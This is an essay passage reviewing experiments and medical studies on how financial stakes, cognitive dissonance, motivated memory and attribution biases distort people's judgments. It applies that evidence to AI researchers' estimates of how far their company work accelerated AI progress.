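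The advisers who had been offered the bonus chose and recommended the risky lottery up to six times as often as the comparison group, although it no longer paid them anything extra. Six times is the largest of the differences, and the ratio alone doesn't show how many advisers the bonus swayed. Since a rate can't exceed 100 percent, at most one in six people in the comparison group can have picked the risky lottery in that case. The rates could have been 90 percent against 15 percent, which would mean the bonus swayed most of the advisers, or 18 percent against 3 percent, which would mean more than four in five still avoided the risky lottery.

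The advisers' choices for themselves are more surprising, because an adviser who doesn't enjoy risk makes herself worse off by taking the risky lottery. One explanation is that the bonus changed her beliefs about the lottery. Chen and Gesche proposed instead that advisers want to appear incorruptible, and the person they want to convince may be themselves. An adviser who recommends the risky lottery while she is paid to, then drops it as soon as the payment stops, has more or less admitted that she did it for the money. She avoids that admission by sticking with it.

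On an LSE blog, Chen and Gesche applied this result to British financial advisers, whom regulators had banned from taking commission. They warned that past commissions might keep biasing advice after the ban. For AI researchers, the same result weakens the case for treating former shareholders as neutral. Suppose a researcher who holds shares estimates that she accelerated AI by two weeks, then sells or donates all her shares and gives the same estimate again. The second estimate no longer protects her wealth, but if she changed it to six months, people would ask whether the shares had influenced the first. Chen and Gesche ran both rounds within the same experiment, so their result can't show whether such an effect lasts for a month or for years.

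### Shares before an election

Unlike someone paid a commission to say something in particular, a researcher receives the same shares whatever she says about acceleration. A field experiment in Israel comes closer to that situation. Jha and Shayo (2016) ran it because of the selection problem, explaining in *Financial Market Exposure Raises Support for Peace* that ordinary data can hardly show how investments affect political views, because people choose what to hold.

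In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) randomly assigned Israeli and Palestinian financial assets to likely voters before the 2015 Israeli elections, and rewarded them for actively trading these assets for up to seven weeks. They sent participants only financial information and no political messages. Compared with people who received no assets, the new investors shifted their votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process. They also became less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

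Jha and Shayo concluded that a direct material incentive to vote a particular way did not cause the change. A single vote almost never decides an election, so nobody could expect to raise the value of her assets by voting for peace. The Israeli investors' views changed anyway, which weakens the objection that a researcher's shares can't influence her estimate because her estimate can't affect the share price.

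Marginal Revolution's *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020) reported a similar result from an experiment in England. Participants received substantial sums to invest over six weeks. Investing in stocks gave them a more right-leaning outlook on questions such as merit and personal responsibility.

Neither result shows that owning assets made people's judgments worse. Somebody who trades shares every week has a reason to read about the economy and may learn that conflict costs more than she had realised, so her new opinion could be better informed than her old one. The same could be true of an AI researcher who comes to think, after two years at a company, that its rivals were closer behind than she had believed before joining. We need a standard to call a change of opinion a bias, and while the judge's award provided one in the accident case, there is no correct vote to compare people's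 votes with.

Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects on votes, which also complicates the explanation. People with Palestinian assets were more likely to connect their assets' performance with peace, so one might expect their votes to have shifted more. Jha and Shayo attributed the similarity to the Palestinian group being less engaged in the experiment and to Israeli stocks performing better while it ran. How much attention people paid to an asset and how well it performed seem to have mattered, as well as what its value depended on.

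### How owners react to news

Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021), in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, compared how people changed their beliefs about the quality of a good with how they should have changed them under Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence. People who didn't own the good came close to the rule. Owners overreacted, becoming more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad news than non-owners who received the same news.

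The rule can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (strength of the evidence)^k

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the news is if the good is high quality than if it is not. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has k = 1, and someone who overreacts has k above 1. Suppose a person thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and then reads a review of a kind that is right 70 percent of the time. The strength of a favourable review is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so she should now be 70 percent confident that the product is good. With k = 1.5 (a value chosen only for illustration), she would be 78 percent confident. After an unfavourable review, her confidence should fall to 30 percent, but with k = 1.5 it would fall to 22 percent.

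Owners usually demand more to give up an object than other people would pay to get it, a gap that economists call the endowment effect. In one of the studies, good reviews of a charger roughly doubled this gap and bad reviews eliminated it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own*.

This differs from wishful thinking, in which people accept good news and explain away bad news. Hirshman, Sussman and colleagues (2019), in *Ownership Alters Learning and Beliefs About Product Attributes*, argued that ownership strengthens the effects of motivated reasoning when the news is good and weakens them when it is bad. They proposed that differences in attention cause the stronger reactions. An owner who pays close attention to news about her property will find it harder to ignore a harsh review.

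For a researcher with equity, the pattern implies that her estimate may depend on when she makes it. She may judge her company's effect on the world too favorably after it publishes an impressive safety result, and too harshly after a serious incident. Overreacting to good news would not necessarily lower her estimate of acceleration. A much stronger model is good news for shareholders, but it is also evidence that the company is advancing the frontier, so an owner who overreacts to its launch could overestimate how far her team accelerated AI. However, these experiments measured beliefs about products, and a shareholder's beliefs about how much her employer has changed the world might not follow the same pattern.

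### From students to researchers with equity

The stakes in these experiments were tiny by comparison. At Anthropic's record share price, 100,000 shares were worth more than a million times the $10 that pairs divided in the accident experiment. The laboratory results show that a small stake can bias people, but not how much a larger one would. The bias might grow with the money, or it might soon reach the limit of what a person can justify to herself. A larger stake could also make people more careful, but mainly when they would lose something by being wrong, and a researcher who underestimates how far she accelerated AI will not normally lose money by it.

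In the laboratory, one side's guesses at the award were almost double the other's. If estimates of acceleration varied by the same factor, researchers with opposite stakes might give estimates of ten and twenty days. The illustrative inputs discussed earlier, each of them defensible, gave answers more than twenty times apart. A bias as large as the litigants' would explain only a small part of that gap, and honest differences about replacement and catch-up could easily explain the rest. But the litigants were guessing a figure that a judge had already fixed and that they might soon hear. The bias could well be larger among researchers, who face a vaguer question and have no prospect of learning the answer.

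Researchers' stakes also last much longer. The Israeli participants traded for at most seven weeks, whereas equity commonly vests over years. After a series of financial scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* to explain failures in auditing. The theory holds that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. It concerns long careers, so a one-hour experiment can hardly test it.

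People might also lose a bias over time by learning from their mistakes. *Creating Convergence* gives reasons to doubt this even for litigants. They would have to go to trial repeatedly and do worse than they expected each time, and they might still blame the judges. A researcher who estimates how far she accelerated AI never finds out whether her estimate was right.

A researcher who wrote down an estimate before the company offered her a job is like the participants who read the file before learning their role, but the early estimate only partly protects her from bias. Much of the evidence about acceleration, such as how the public received ChatGPT and how fast rivals caught up, appeared after many researchers had taken their jobs, so they already had a stake when they read it.

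Finally, the experimenters assigned people their stakes at random, whereas AI researchers chose theirs. Someone who already thought that a company made little difference to the pace of AI can be swayed less by owning its shares than a person picked at random. But choosing to join an AI company also gives a researcher a decision to defend, which is a stake that students made plaintiffs by a coin toss did not have.

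## Experiments on how people judge what they have already done

A researcher who has spent several years at an AI company is judging her own past when she estimates how far she accelerated AI. Critics who distrust such estimates often invoke cognitive dissonance. They argue that she can't undo the work, so she eases her discomfort by deciding that it did little harm. The experimental evidence for this explanation is weaker than its fame suggests. The theory in its original form also predicts that people who were well paid for what they did will feel less need to justify it this way, which is awkward for the critics.

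### Paying people to call a dull task fun

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) gave Stanford students deliberately tedious work. The students spent half an hour filling a tray with spools, emptying it and refilling it, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that his usual assistant couldn't come, and offered some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant, who was really an undergraduate working for the experimenters, that the experiment had been enjoyable. He did not ask a control group to do this. Afterwards an interviewer, who seemed to belong to a different study, asked all the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

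The control group's average rating was −0.45. The students who had lied for $20 gave almost the same rating, averaging −0.05, but those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35, so the smaller payment changed opinions more.

Festinger and Carlsmith had predicted this. In their theory, the strength of the dissonance depends on D/(D + C), where D stands for all the thoughts that clash with what the person did and C for all those that fit with it. A large payment is a reason for having told the lie, so it increases C. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 4 for both people, and C is 1 for someone paid $1 and 12 for someone paid $20. The ratio is then 0.8 for the first person and 0.25 for the second, so the second has much less discomfort to relieve by changing her mind about the pegs.

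In this theory, equity plays the same role as the $20 payment. A researcher who can tell herself she did the work for the money has less need to believe it was harmless, so someone who took a pay cut to work on safety should feel the most pressure to revise her beliefs. But a researcher who believes she joined for safety may find the money embarrassing, and her shares would then increase the dissonance. A critic can therefore use the theory to explain a researcher's low estimate of how far she accelerated AI whether she is rich or poor.

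The experiment was also small, with 20 students per group in the analysis. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of another 11 students, seven of the 27 in the $1 group and four of the 24 in the $20 group. Five had become suspicious about the payment, and others had refused the money or told the next participant the truth. People who won't lie about a task may also be the least likely to change their opinion of it, so leaving them out could exaggerate how much opinions changed.

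### Thirty-nine laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt rather than how much they earned. They asked participants to write an essay against their own opinion, reminding some that they could refuse and telling others to start. According to the theory, people who chose to write the essay can't blame the experimenter for it, so they should change their opinions more.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed the answers of 3,822. In most laboratories, the essay argued for higher tuition fees at the students' own university. A control group freely chose to write about other policies the university should look into. All ratings in the table use a scale from 1 to 9, and the last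 column covers only students who had also given their opinion in an earlier survey.

| Group | Felt free to refuse | Support for the policy after writing | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for the policy, free choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Essay for the policy, no choice offered | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Essay on other topics, free choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but did not detectably change their opinions. Psychologists often express the difference between two groups as d, the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Between the free-choice and no-choice groups, d was −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. In an earlier pooled analysis of this kind of experiment, d was 0.81. Vaidis and colleagues had based their design on a 1983 experiment with ten people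 per group, in which d was 2.40.

Students who had chosen to argue for higher fees ended up 0.46 points more favourable to them than the control group (d = 0.26). They may have persuaded themselves, because someone who has to think of three arguments for higher fees may find that one of them is good. Dissonance could also explain the change, since these students reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the control group. But among those who had freely argued for higher fees, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort drove the change. Strong opponents of higher fees, however, could well have been both uncomfortable and hard to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues cautioned that they had not designed the study to settle what caused the change.

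Critics objected that students who were offered no choice still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that researchers in nine earlier studies had found even higher ratings in the same condition and still read their results as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed their opinions more. But dissonance may not explain this, because a student with firm opinions might both feel less free while writing and be less willing to change her mind.

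Sleegers and colleagues agreed that one failed replication doesn't disprove the theory. The replication also didn't test the comparison between $1 and $20. But the older evidence is thin. In the 104 earlier essay experiments they examined, the average group had about 17 people, and none of the researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance. An experiment needs about 86 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and none of those experiments had that many.

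They also worried that the theory is too loosely specified to refute. If people's opinions don't change, a defender can say they relieved their discomfort in some other way, perhaps by deciding the issue was trivial. The same problem arises when a critic blames dissonance for a researcher's low estimate of acceleration, because the critic could also have explained a high estimate by saying the researcher relieved her discomfort by confessing.

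### The flood that never came

Much of the theory's fame comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, the group had made little effort to recruit people beforehand, but when the flood didn't come, it kept its beliefs and began spreading them eagerly.

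Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' newly unsealed notes. The notes describe members recruiting hard before the prophesied date, including what Festinger and Schachter themselves called "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids" when some teenagers visited. Kelly also found that the book treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower explained their beliefs to a cemetery plot salesman for over an hour, and the book placed this in a period of minimal recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had missed a first appointment, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book used this as an example of the group's energetic recruiting.

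The observers also influenced the group, which regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, walked out, and asked Charles Laughead, one of Martin's chief followers, to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything, adding "I can't afford to doubt." His reply is a strong illustration of dissonance, but he gave it to reassure a man who was only pretending to waver. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin began to write the message explaining why the flood had not come.

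The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, which Kelly treats as giving up the prophecy. She may also have revised her memory of what she had believed. She and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens, and the historian Aaron Gulyas said in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly could have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFOs had deepened. Gulyas accepted that the study had ethical problems but thought its flaws damaged the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly suggested. Still, the book can no longer serve as evidence that a failed prediction makes believers recruit harder. Kelly notes that researchers who followed other groups through failed prophecies generally did not find this either.

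The evidence supports only a modest version of the theory. People feel uncomfortable when they argue against their own opinion, and afterwards their opinion moves slightly towards what they argued. The largest test found no sign that it moves further when people freely choose to argue this way, and self-persuasion may explain the shift. Five minutes of writing is also a very mild commitment compared with a career. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint commentary on the replication, draws on studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people went through far more.

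"Cognitive dissonance" is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a self-assessment. But the essay result suggests checking whether the researcher has spent years making her employer's case to journalists, recruits or old friends. If she has, her opinion may have moved a little towards that case, whether she volunteered or her manager asked her to do it.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The replacement argument can be a claim about consequences, that refusing would have changed little because rivals would soon have done the same work. It can also be an excuse, that nobody should blame the person who did the work because somebody was bound to do it. Evidence about rivals can show whether the claim is true, but the excuse only has to sound plausible to the person who uses it. Even a true claim may not excuse her. Most people would blame someone who buys a stolen bicycle, even if she was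 right that another buyer was waiting.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested how people behave when their own refusal may not matter. Participants could take money and let a mouse die, or refuse the money and save the mouse. In one condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the other, eight people decided at the same time about eight mice, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money, so one person's refusal could save the mice only if the other seven also refused.

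More people took the money when they decided in groups. Falk and colleagues also asked participants how likely they thought their own decision was to determine the outcome, and concluded that these beliefs were a main cause of the difference. A second experiment, with charitable donations at stake instead of mice, gave the same result.

Someone who takes the money because refusal seems pointless may not be deceiving themselves. If each of the other seven people refuses with probability q, then refusing saves 8 × q⁷ mice on average. At q = 0.5 that is about 0.06 of a mouse, far less than the one mouse saved by refusing when deciding alone. But at q = 0.9 it is about 3.8 mice, so refusing does more good in the group. Refusing saves the same number in both conditions when q is about 0.74. Someone who wants the money therefore has a motive to believe that the others are greedy, and a fairly small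 change in that belief can change whether refusing seems to do more good in the group or alone.

Participants might have adjusted their beliefs in this way to justify taking the money. To check, the experimenters put the same question about probabilities to observers who had no decision to make, and the observers' answers supported the participants' answers. Readers of a researcher's self-assessment could similarly ask people with no stake how soon rivals would have done the work. If those people knew less about the rivals than the researcher did, their answers wouldn't settle whether the self-assessment was biased, but a large difference between their estimates and the researcher's would still need explaining.

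The argument can also become true because people act on it. If all eight people take the money because they expect the others to, each can correctly say that refusing alone would have saved no mice, but together they killed eight mice they could have saved. The same can happen when AI researchers each argue that the others would have replaced them.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, tested the excuse more directly by asking whether people are more willing to act selfishly when somebody else could take the same selfish action if they declined. Being replaceable made participants more willing to take the action when there was no social norm against it, but not when people generally agreed that it was immoral.

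If participants had cared only about consequences, being replaceable should have mattered in both situations, because refusing prevented no more harm in one than in the other. The difference suggests that people argue they are replaceable mainly when they don't expect others to condemn the action regardless. This seems to be true of work at AI companies, since even people who fear AI disagree about whether it is wrong to work there. That makes the excuse easier to use than it would be in a profession with a settled rule, but it doesn't make the claim about rivals any less likely to be true.

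### Remembering oneself as more generous

A self-assessment also depends on memory. A researcher may have to recall what she expected when she took the job, which warnings she heard, and how close she thought rivals were. Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) tested whether people remember their own conduct as better than it was in *Motivated Misremembering of Selfish Decisions*. Participants divided money between themselves and a stranger and later tried to recall how much they had given. They tended to remember giving more than they had, even when the experimenters paid them for remembering correctly.

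Some of this could happen without any motive, because someone who gave nothing can only misremember giving more. But the errors came mainly from people who had given less than they considered fair, whether their standard was high or low. The errors also disappeared when participants no longer felt responsible for the unfair division, which a limit on the direction of error wouldn't explain.

This finding should concern readers of self-assessments by people who joined AI companies out of concern for safety, because such people have demanding standards for their own conduct. If a researcher now thinks her work fell short of those standards, she may remember being more worried, or pushing harder for caution, than her emails would show. A researcher who is convinced that somebody else would have done the work may not feel responsible for it, and so may have less need to misremember. Her account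 could then be accurate even if she is wrong that somebody else would have done the work.

Participants in these experiments recalled a sum of money soon after giving it away. A researcher is recalling her beliefs from several years ago, and ChatGPT and its rivals have since changed what people think was obvious. Wishful thinking and hindsight have had more opportunity to distort her memory. An email or forum post from before she took the job is better evidence of what she expected than anything she says about it now.

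### Who gets the credit, and who gets the blame

*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) pooled hundreds of studies of how people explain good and bad events in their lives. People were much more likely to attribute good events than bad ones to something lasting and general about themselves. The bias appeared in almost every group studied but was smaller in samples from Asia and among people with depression.

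These studies suggest that an AI researcher will say "we made the model helpful" about a success and "the market was moving that way" about a harm. However, they compared a good event with a bad one, whereas the release of a popular AI product can be both. Her explanation may therefore depend on whether she is thinking about the benefit or the harm. People who want AI to arrive sooner would count accelerating it as an achievement, so the same bias should make them overstate how much they did so.

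In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked husbands and wives separately how much of the responsibility each had for various household activities. A couple's two answers tended to add up to more than 100%, even for undesirable activities such as causing arguments. People also gave more examples of their own contributions than of their spouse's.

Ross and Sicoly's main explanation was that people recall their own contributions more easily than other people's. A wife, for example, was present for everything she did but missed much of what her husband did. This explanation doesn't require a wish to look good, so it can also apply to bad results. In another of their studies, students took less responsibility for their theses when the question drew their attention to their supervisors' contributions. A researcher may likewise give a lower estimate of her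 share in a joint project if she first lists what each colleague did.

Investigators can look for this error in a research team by asking each member what share they contributed and adding up the answers. If five co-authors each claim 30 percent, the total is 150 percent, so their claims are on average 50 percent too high. This method works only if members estimate shares of a fixed total, rather than what would have been lost without each person.

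### Errors in opposite directions

Egocentric memory should make researchers overstate how far they accelerated AI, because they remember their own late nights, failed experiments and clever fixes but know little about parallel work at other laboratories. Avoidance of blame should make them understate it, at least if they think the acceleration was harmful. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Couples accepted too much responsibility for causing arguments, but causing an argument is a small fault, and the other person was usually there to see it. Responsibility for hastening a technology that might kill people would be much harder to accept, and nobody can observe what would have happened without a given researcher's work.

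The two biases may affect different parts of the estimate. A researcher's memory mostly affects her estimate of her share of the progress, while the wish to avoid blame can affect her beliefs about rivals. Suppose that her true share of four years of progress was 1 percent, that others would have supplied half of her contribution anyway, and that later catch-up erased half of the remaining lead. She then accelerated AI by 3.7 days. If she overstates her share as 1.5 percent, she gets 5.5 days. If she also tells herself that others would have supplied 75 percent of her contribution, her estimate falls to 2.7 days, which is too low even though she overstated her share.

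Her final estimate could therefore be close to the truth because two large errors cancelled out. It is more informative to compare the share she gives herself with the share her colleagues would give her, and her beliefs about rivals with the judgment of people who worked for them. Statements she made for other purposes can also help. In a job application or a case for promotion, she had a strong incentive to present her contribution as large. If she later calls her effect on AI progress tiny, the two statements may still be consistent, because a person can do most of the work on a method that somebody else was about to invent. But the low estimate then depends almost entirely on what she believes about her rivals.

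## Professionals' judgments in matters where they have a stake

The students who guessed a judge's award had a few dollars or grade points at stake. Doctors, bankers and engineers make judgments that can affect their salaries, shares and reputations, so their situation is closer to that of an AI researcher with equity. Researchers have compared many of these judgments with those of people who had less to gain. But professionals choose their employers and funders, so selection is again a problem in these comparisons.

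### Company money in medical research

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 percent of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, a risk ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 percent of the sponsored studies did. For side effects the risk ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, and its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

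Careless methods don't seem to be the reason. Cochrane found no difference in how the two groups of studies randomised patients or followed them up, and the sponsored studies were more often properly blinded, meaning people in the trial did not know who was getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks on study quality miss. However, a company can also improve its success rate without anyone misjudging anything, by dropping weak drugs early and paying for large trials only of those it expects to work.

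Cochrane also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones (a risk ratio of 0.83, from six papers). If 90 percent of independent studies had conclusions that matched their results, about 75 percent of sponsored ones would. This difference is harder to explain by the choice of promising drugs, which should improve results and conclusions together.

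*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that independent animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, measured larger benefits than company-sponsored ones. Yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 independent studies. The difference in conclusions is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it suggests that a stake may affect how people interpret their data even when the data aren't more favourable. This matters for researchers' estimates of how far they accelerated AI, because those estimates consist almost entirely of interpretation.

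### Investigators who own shares

A doctor who owns shares in a company has a different stake from one whose hospital receives a grant from it. *The ties that bind* (Lundh and Bero, 2017) describes a study by Ahn and colleagues (2017) of personal ties in a random sample of 195 drug trials from 2013. Trials were more likely to report favourable results if their lead investigators had financial ties to drug manufacturers. The odds ratio was 3.37 after adjusting for funding source and sample size, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials. Industry funding had no clear association with the results once the analysis accounted for personal ties. Lundh and Bero cautioned that funding and personal ties are hard to separate, because investigators with ties often run trials that companies pay for.

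An *odds ratio* can make a difference look larger than it is. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding favoured the company's product, as did 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding. The odds are 279 to 24 in the first group and 85 to 21 in the second, so the odds ratio is 2.9. But 92% of the first group favoured the product and 80% of the second did, so favourable results were only 1.15 times as common in the first group.

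*Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) provides the closest medical parallel to an AI researcher's equity. It examined 509 trials from three leading medical journals. In 81 of these, at least one author declared shares in the company that funded the trial. The results favoured the treatment being tested in 75 percent of those trials and, the paper's counts imply, in 40 percent of the others.

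Many of those other trials had no company funding, so this comparison mixes the effect of shares with the effect of funding. A fairer comparison uses only the 148 trials funded solely by companies, 74 of which had a shareholder among the authors. The published counts imply that 54 to 61 of these 74 trials (73 to 82 percent) had favourable results, compared with 43 to 53 percent of the 74 without a declared shareholder.

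Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also adjusted for funding and other ties, such as fees and employment, and found that shares were the only tie still clearly associated with favourable results, with an odds ratio of 3.53. They advised caution because the ties overlap too much for a statistical model to separate them cleanly.

The association has other possible explanations. A trial counted as having a shareholder if any author owned shares, and large trials probably have more authors. Large trials are also better at detecting a real benefit, so some of the association could come from trial size, which the adjustment did not include. A company might also assign its own staff, many of whom own shares, to the trials it has most hope for. Finally, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado noted that a successful trial can directly raise the value of an investigator's shares. A researcher can't expect that gain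 from giving a low estimate of how far they accelerated AI.

*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* covered 178 trials in hand surgery and found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. An earlier study of major cardiovascular trials, cited by Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, also found no link between investigators' declared ties and results. Such a relationship is common in medicine, but one can't assume it exists in every specialty, let alone in a different profession.

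### Opinions about the same drug

Trial results depend partly on whether the drug works, but commentators in the controversy over rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, were interpreting the same evidence, much as the participants in the accident experiment did. A 2007 analysis of small trials had linked the drug to heart attacks, and the interim report of a larger trial followed. In *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone*, Wang, McCoy and colleagues (2010) collected 202 articles that commented on the danger. Two reviewers who did not know about the authors' finances judged each article's position.

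Of the 31 authors who thought the drug did not increase the risk, 29 had financial ties to pharmaceutical companies, compared with 18 of the 65 who thought it did. The first group was 3.38 times as likely to have ties. The other 84 authors were neutral. Among the authors who took a side, 29 of the 47 with ties favoured the drug (62 percent), compared with 2 of the 49 without ties (4 percent).

A Cochrane review by Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern across many drugs and devices. Authors and committee members with financial ties were 1.26 times as likely as those without to make favourable recommendations. The ratio was largest, at 2.62, for opinion pieces, where writers presumably have the most freedom to choose what to emphasise. But the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.91 to 7.55, so opinion pieces may not differ from clinical guidelines, where the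 ratio was 1.26.

Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study of stakes other than money. In that study, medical guidelines were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening if radiologists had helped write them. Radiologists interpret the scans, so screening makes their specialty more important, but they may also know more about its benefits. The study covered just 12 guidelines, and its result could be due to chance. It is still a useful comparison to the situation of a safety researcher who owns no shares but has built a career on one method.

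| Stake | Judgment or result | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sponsored the study | Product worked | Risk ratio 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | Cochrane, 2017 |
| Company sponsored the study | Favourable conclusion | Risk ratio 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | Cochrane, 2017 |
| Lead investigator had ties to drug manufacturers | Favourable trial result | Odds ratio 3.37 | 1.43–7.9 | Applied Clinical Trials |
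| An author owned shares in the funder | Favourable trial result | Odds ratio 3.53 | 1.59–7.86 | Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado |
| Author or committee member had financial ties | Favourable recommendation | Risk ratio 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 | Cochrane, 2020 |
| Author had ties to pharmaceutical companies | Favourable view of rosiglitazone | Rate ratio 3.38 (frequency of ties, by view) | 2.26–5.06 | Wang and colleagues |

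### Why the ratios can't separate bias from selection

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that people who already thought well of rosiglitazone may have been more likely to form relationships with its makers. Their counts show how much this could matter. If the money changed nobody's mind, companies formed ties with 94 percent of the authors who already thought the drug safe and 28 percent of those who thought it dangerous, perhaps because they invited people whose lectures they liked. If companies instead formed ties without regard to opinion, only about two of the 47 authors with ties would have favoured the drug without the money, and the money would have won over another 27.

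The data are equally consistent with the ties having changed no opinions, almost all the favourable ones, or any number in between. Counting more authors would make the percentages more precise but would not show which of these is true.

If money influences opinions, authors with financial ties to the makers of pioglitazone, the main rival drug, should have been more critical of rosiglitazone. Wang and colleagues found 29 articles that strongly recommended pioglitazone instead, and 25 of them had authors with ties to its makers. But 82 percent of the authors with ties to pioglitazone's makers also had ties to rosiglitazone's maker, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of money from either drug's makers.

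A person's profession can also produce both their financial stake and their opinion. Endocrinologists, who treat diabetes, are more likely than cardiologists to work with the makers of diabetes drugs, and they may care more about controlling blood sugar, while cardiologists may be more alarmed by heart attacks. In AI, someone who trains the largest models may own more shares than an outsider and also know more about how close rival laboratories are.

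Investigators can adjust for a doctor's specialty, which is on record, but rarely for what the doctor privately thought of a drug before the first payment. Experiments that assign stakes at random do find an effect on judgment, so influence probably explains some of the gap in medicine, though the medical figures don't show how much.

### Bankers' houses, bets at Google and World Bank projects

A published opinion may not be what its author believes, so some economists have looked at what people do with their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages into investments. According to one popular account of the 2008 financial crisis, such people knew house prices would collapse and kept selling the investments for the bonuses. If so, they should have been careful with their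 own homes in the years before the crash, for example by selling or at least putting off buying a bigger house.

Cheng and colleagues compared securitisation managers with lawyers and with financial analysts who didn't specialise in property, since people also buy houses for reasons unrelated to prices, such as having children. On average, the securitisation managers were no better at timing the market, and some groups of them increased their exposure to housing particularly aggressively. This is strong evidence against deliberate misstatement, because a manager who secretly expected a crash would have been risking her own savings. It doesn't show that bonuses created the optimism, since people who were confident about housing may have been more likely to go into mortgage finance.

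AI researchers could be just as sincere and wrong, but their estimates of acceleration have no obvious equivalent of the house purchase. A researcher who keeps her shares shows that she expects the company to do well, but she could expect that whether she accelerated AI by two weeks or by a year.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied betting as another way to measure beliefs. Google let its employees bet on questions about the company, such as whether a project would finish on time, and rewarded successful traders with prizes. The market prices were fairly accurate and often beat the forecasts of the company's experts. The most notable error was optimism about outcomes good for Google. In an earlier analysis of the Google data, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that new employees were more likely to bet optimistically, and that the optimism was stronger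 on days when Google's shares were rising.

The employees were optimistic even though they stood to gain from being accurate, so most of them probably believed in their bets. Enthusiasm for a new employer could explain this optimism as well as owning shares could. The errors tended to shrink over time, partly because more experienced traders bet against them. Those traders could learn because they eventually found out the answer to each question, whereas AI researchers never find out how far they actually accelerated AI.

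World Bank staff offer a closer comparison because they have to grade their own work. When a project ends, the team responsible writes a report and rates the outcome. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then reviews the report and gives its own rating. The evaluators have lowered more ratings than they have raised, as one would expect if staff favour their own projects. But evaluators have a stake as well, since a reviewer who always agreed with the staff would look unnecessary. They also rely heavily on the staff's report, so they may miss some problems. Their ratings are a useful second opinion but can't serve as the correct answer in the way the judge's award did.

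World Bank teams also know that someone will check their ratings, which may restrain them. An AI researcher who publishes an estimate on a blog can expect comments, but few commenters will have seen what happened inside her company.

### Researchers who changed their minds

Professionals with a stake can also correct themselves. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer and colleagues (2021) published statements from 13 psychologists explaining why they had lost confidence in one of their own findings, an effort they called the Loss-of-Confidence Project. They also surveyed researchers in several disciplines and found that such doubts were common but seldom became public.

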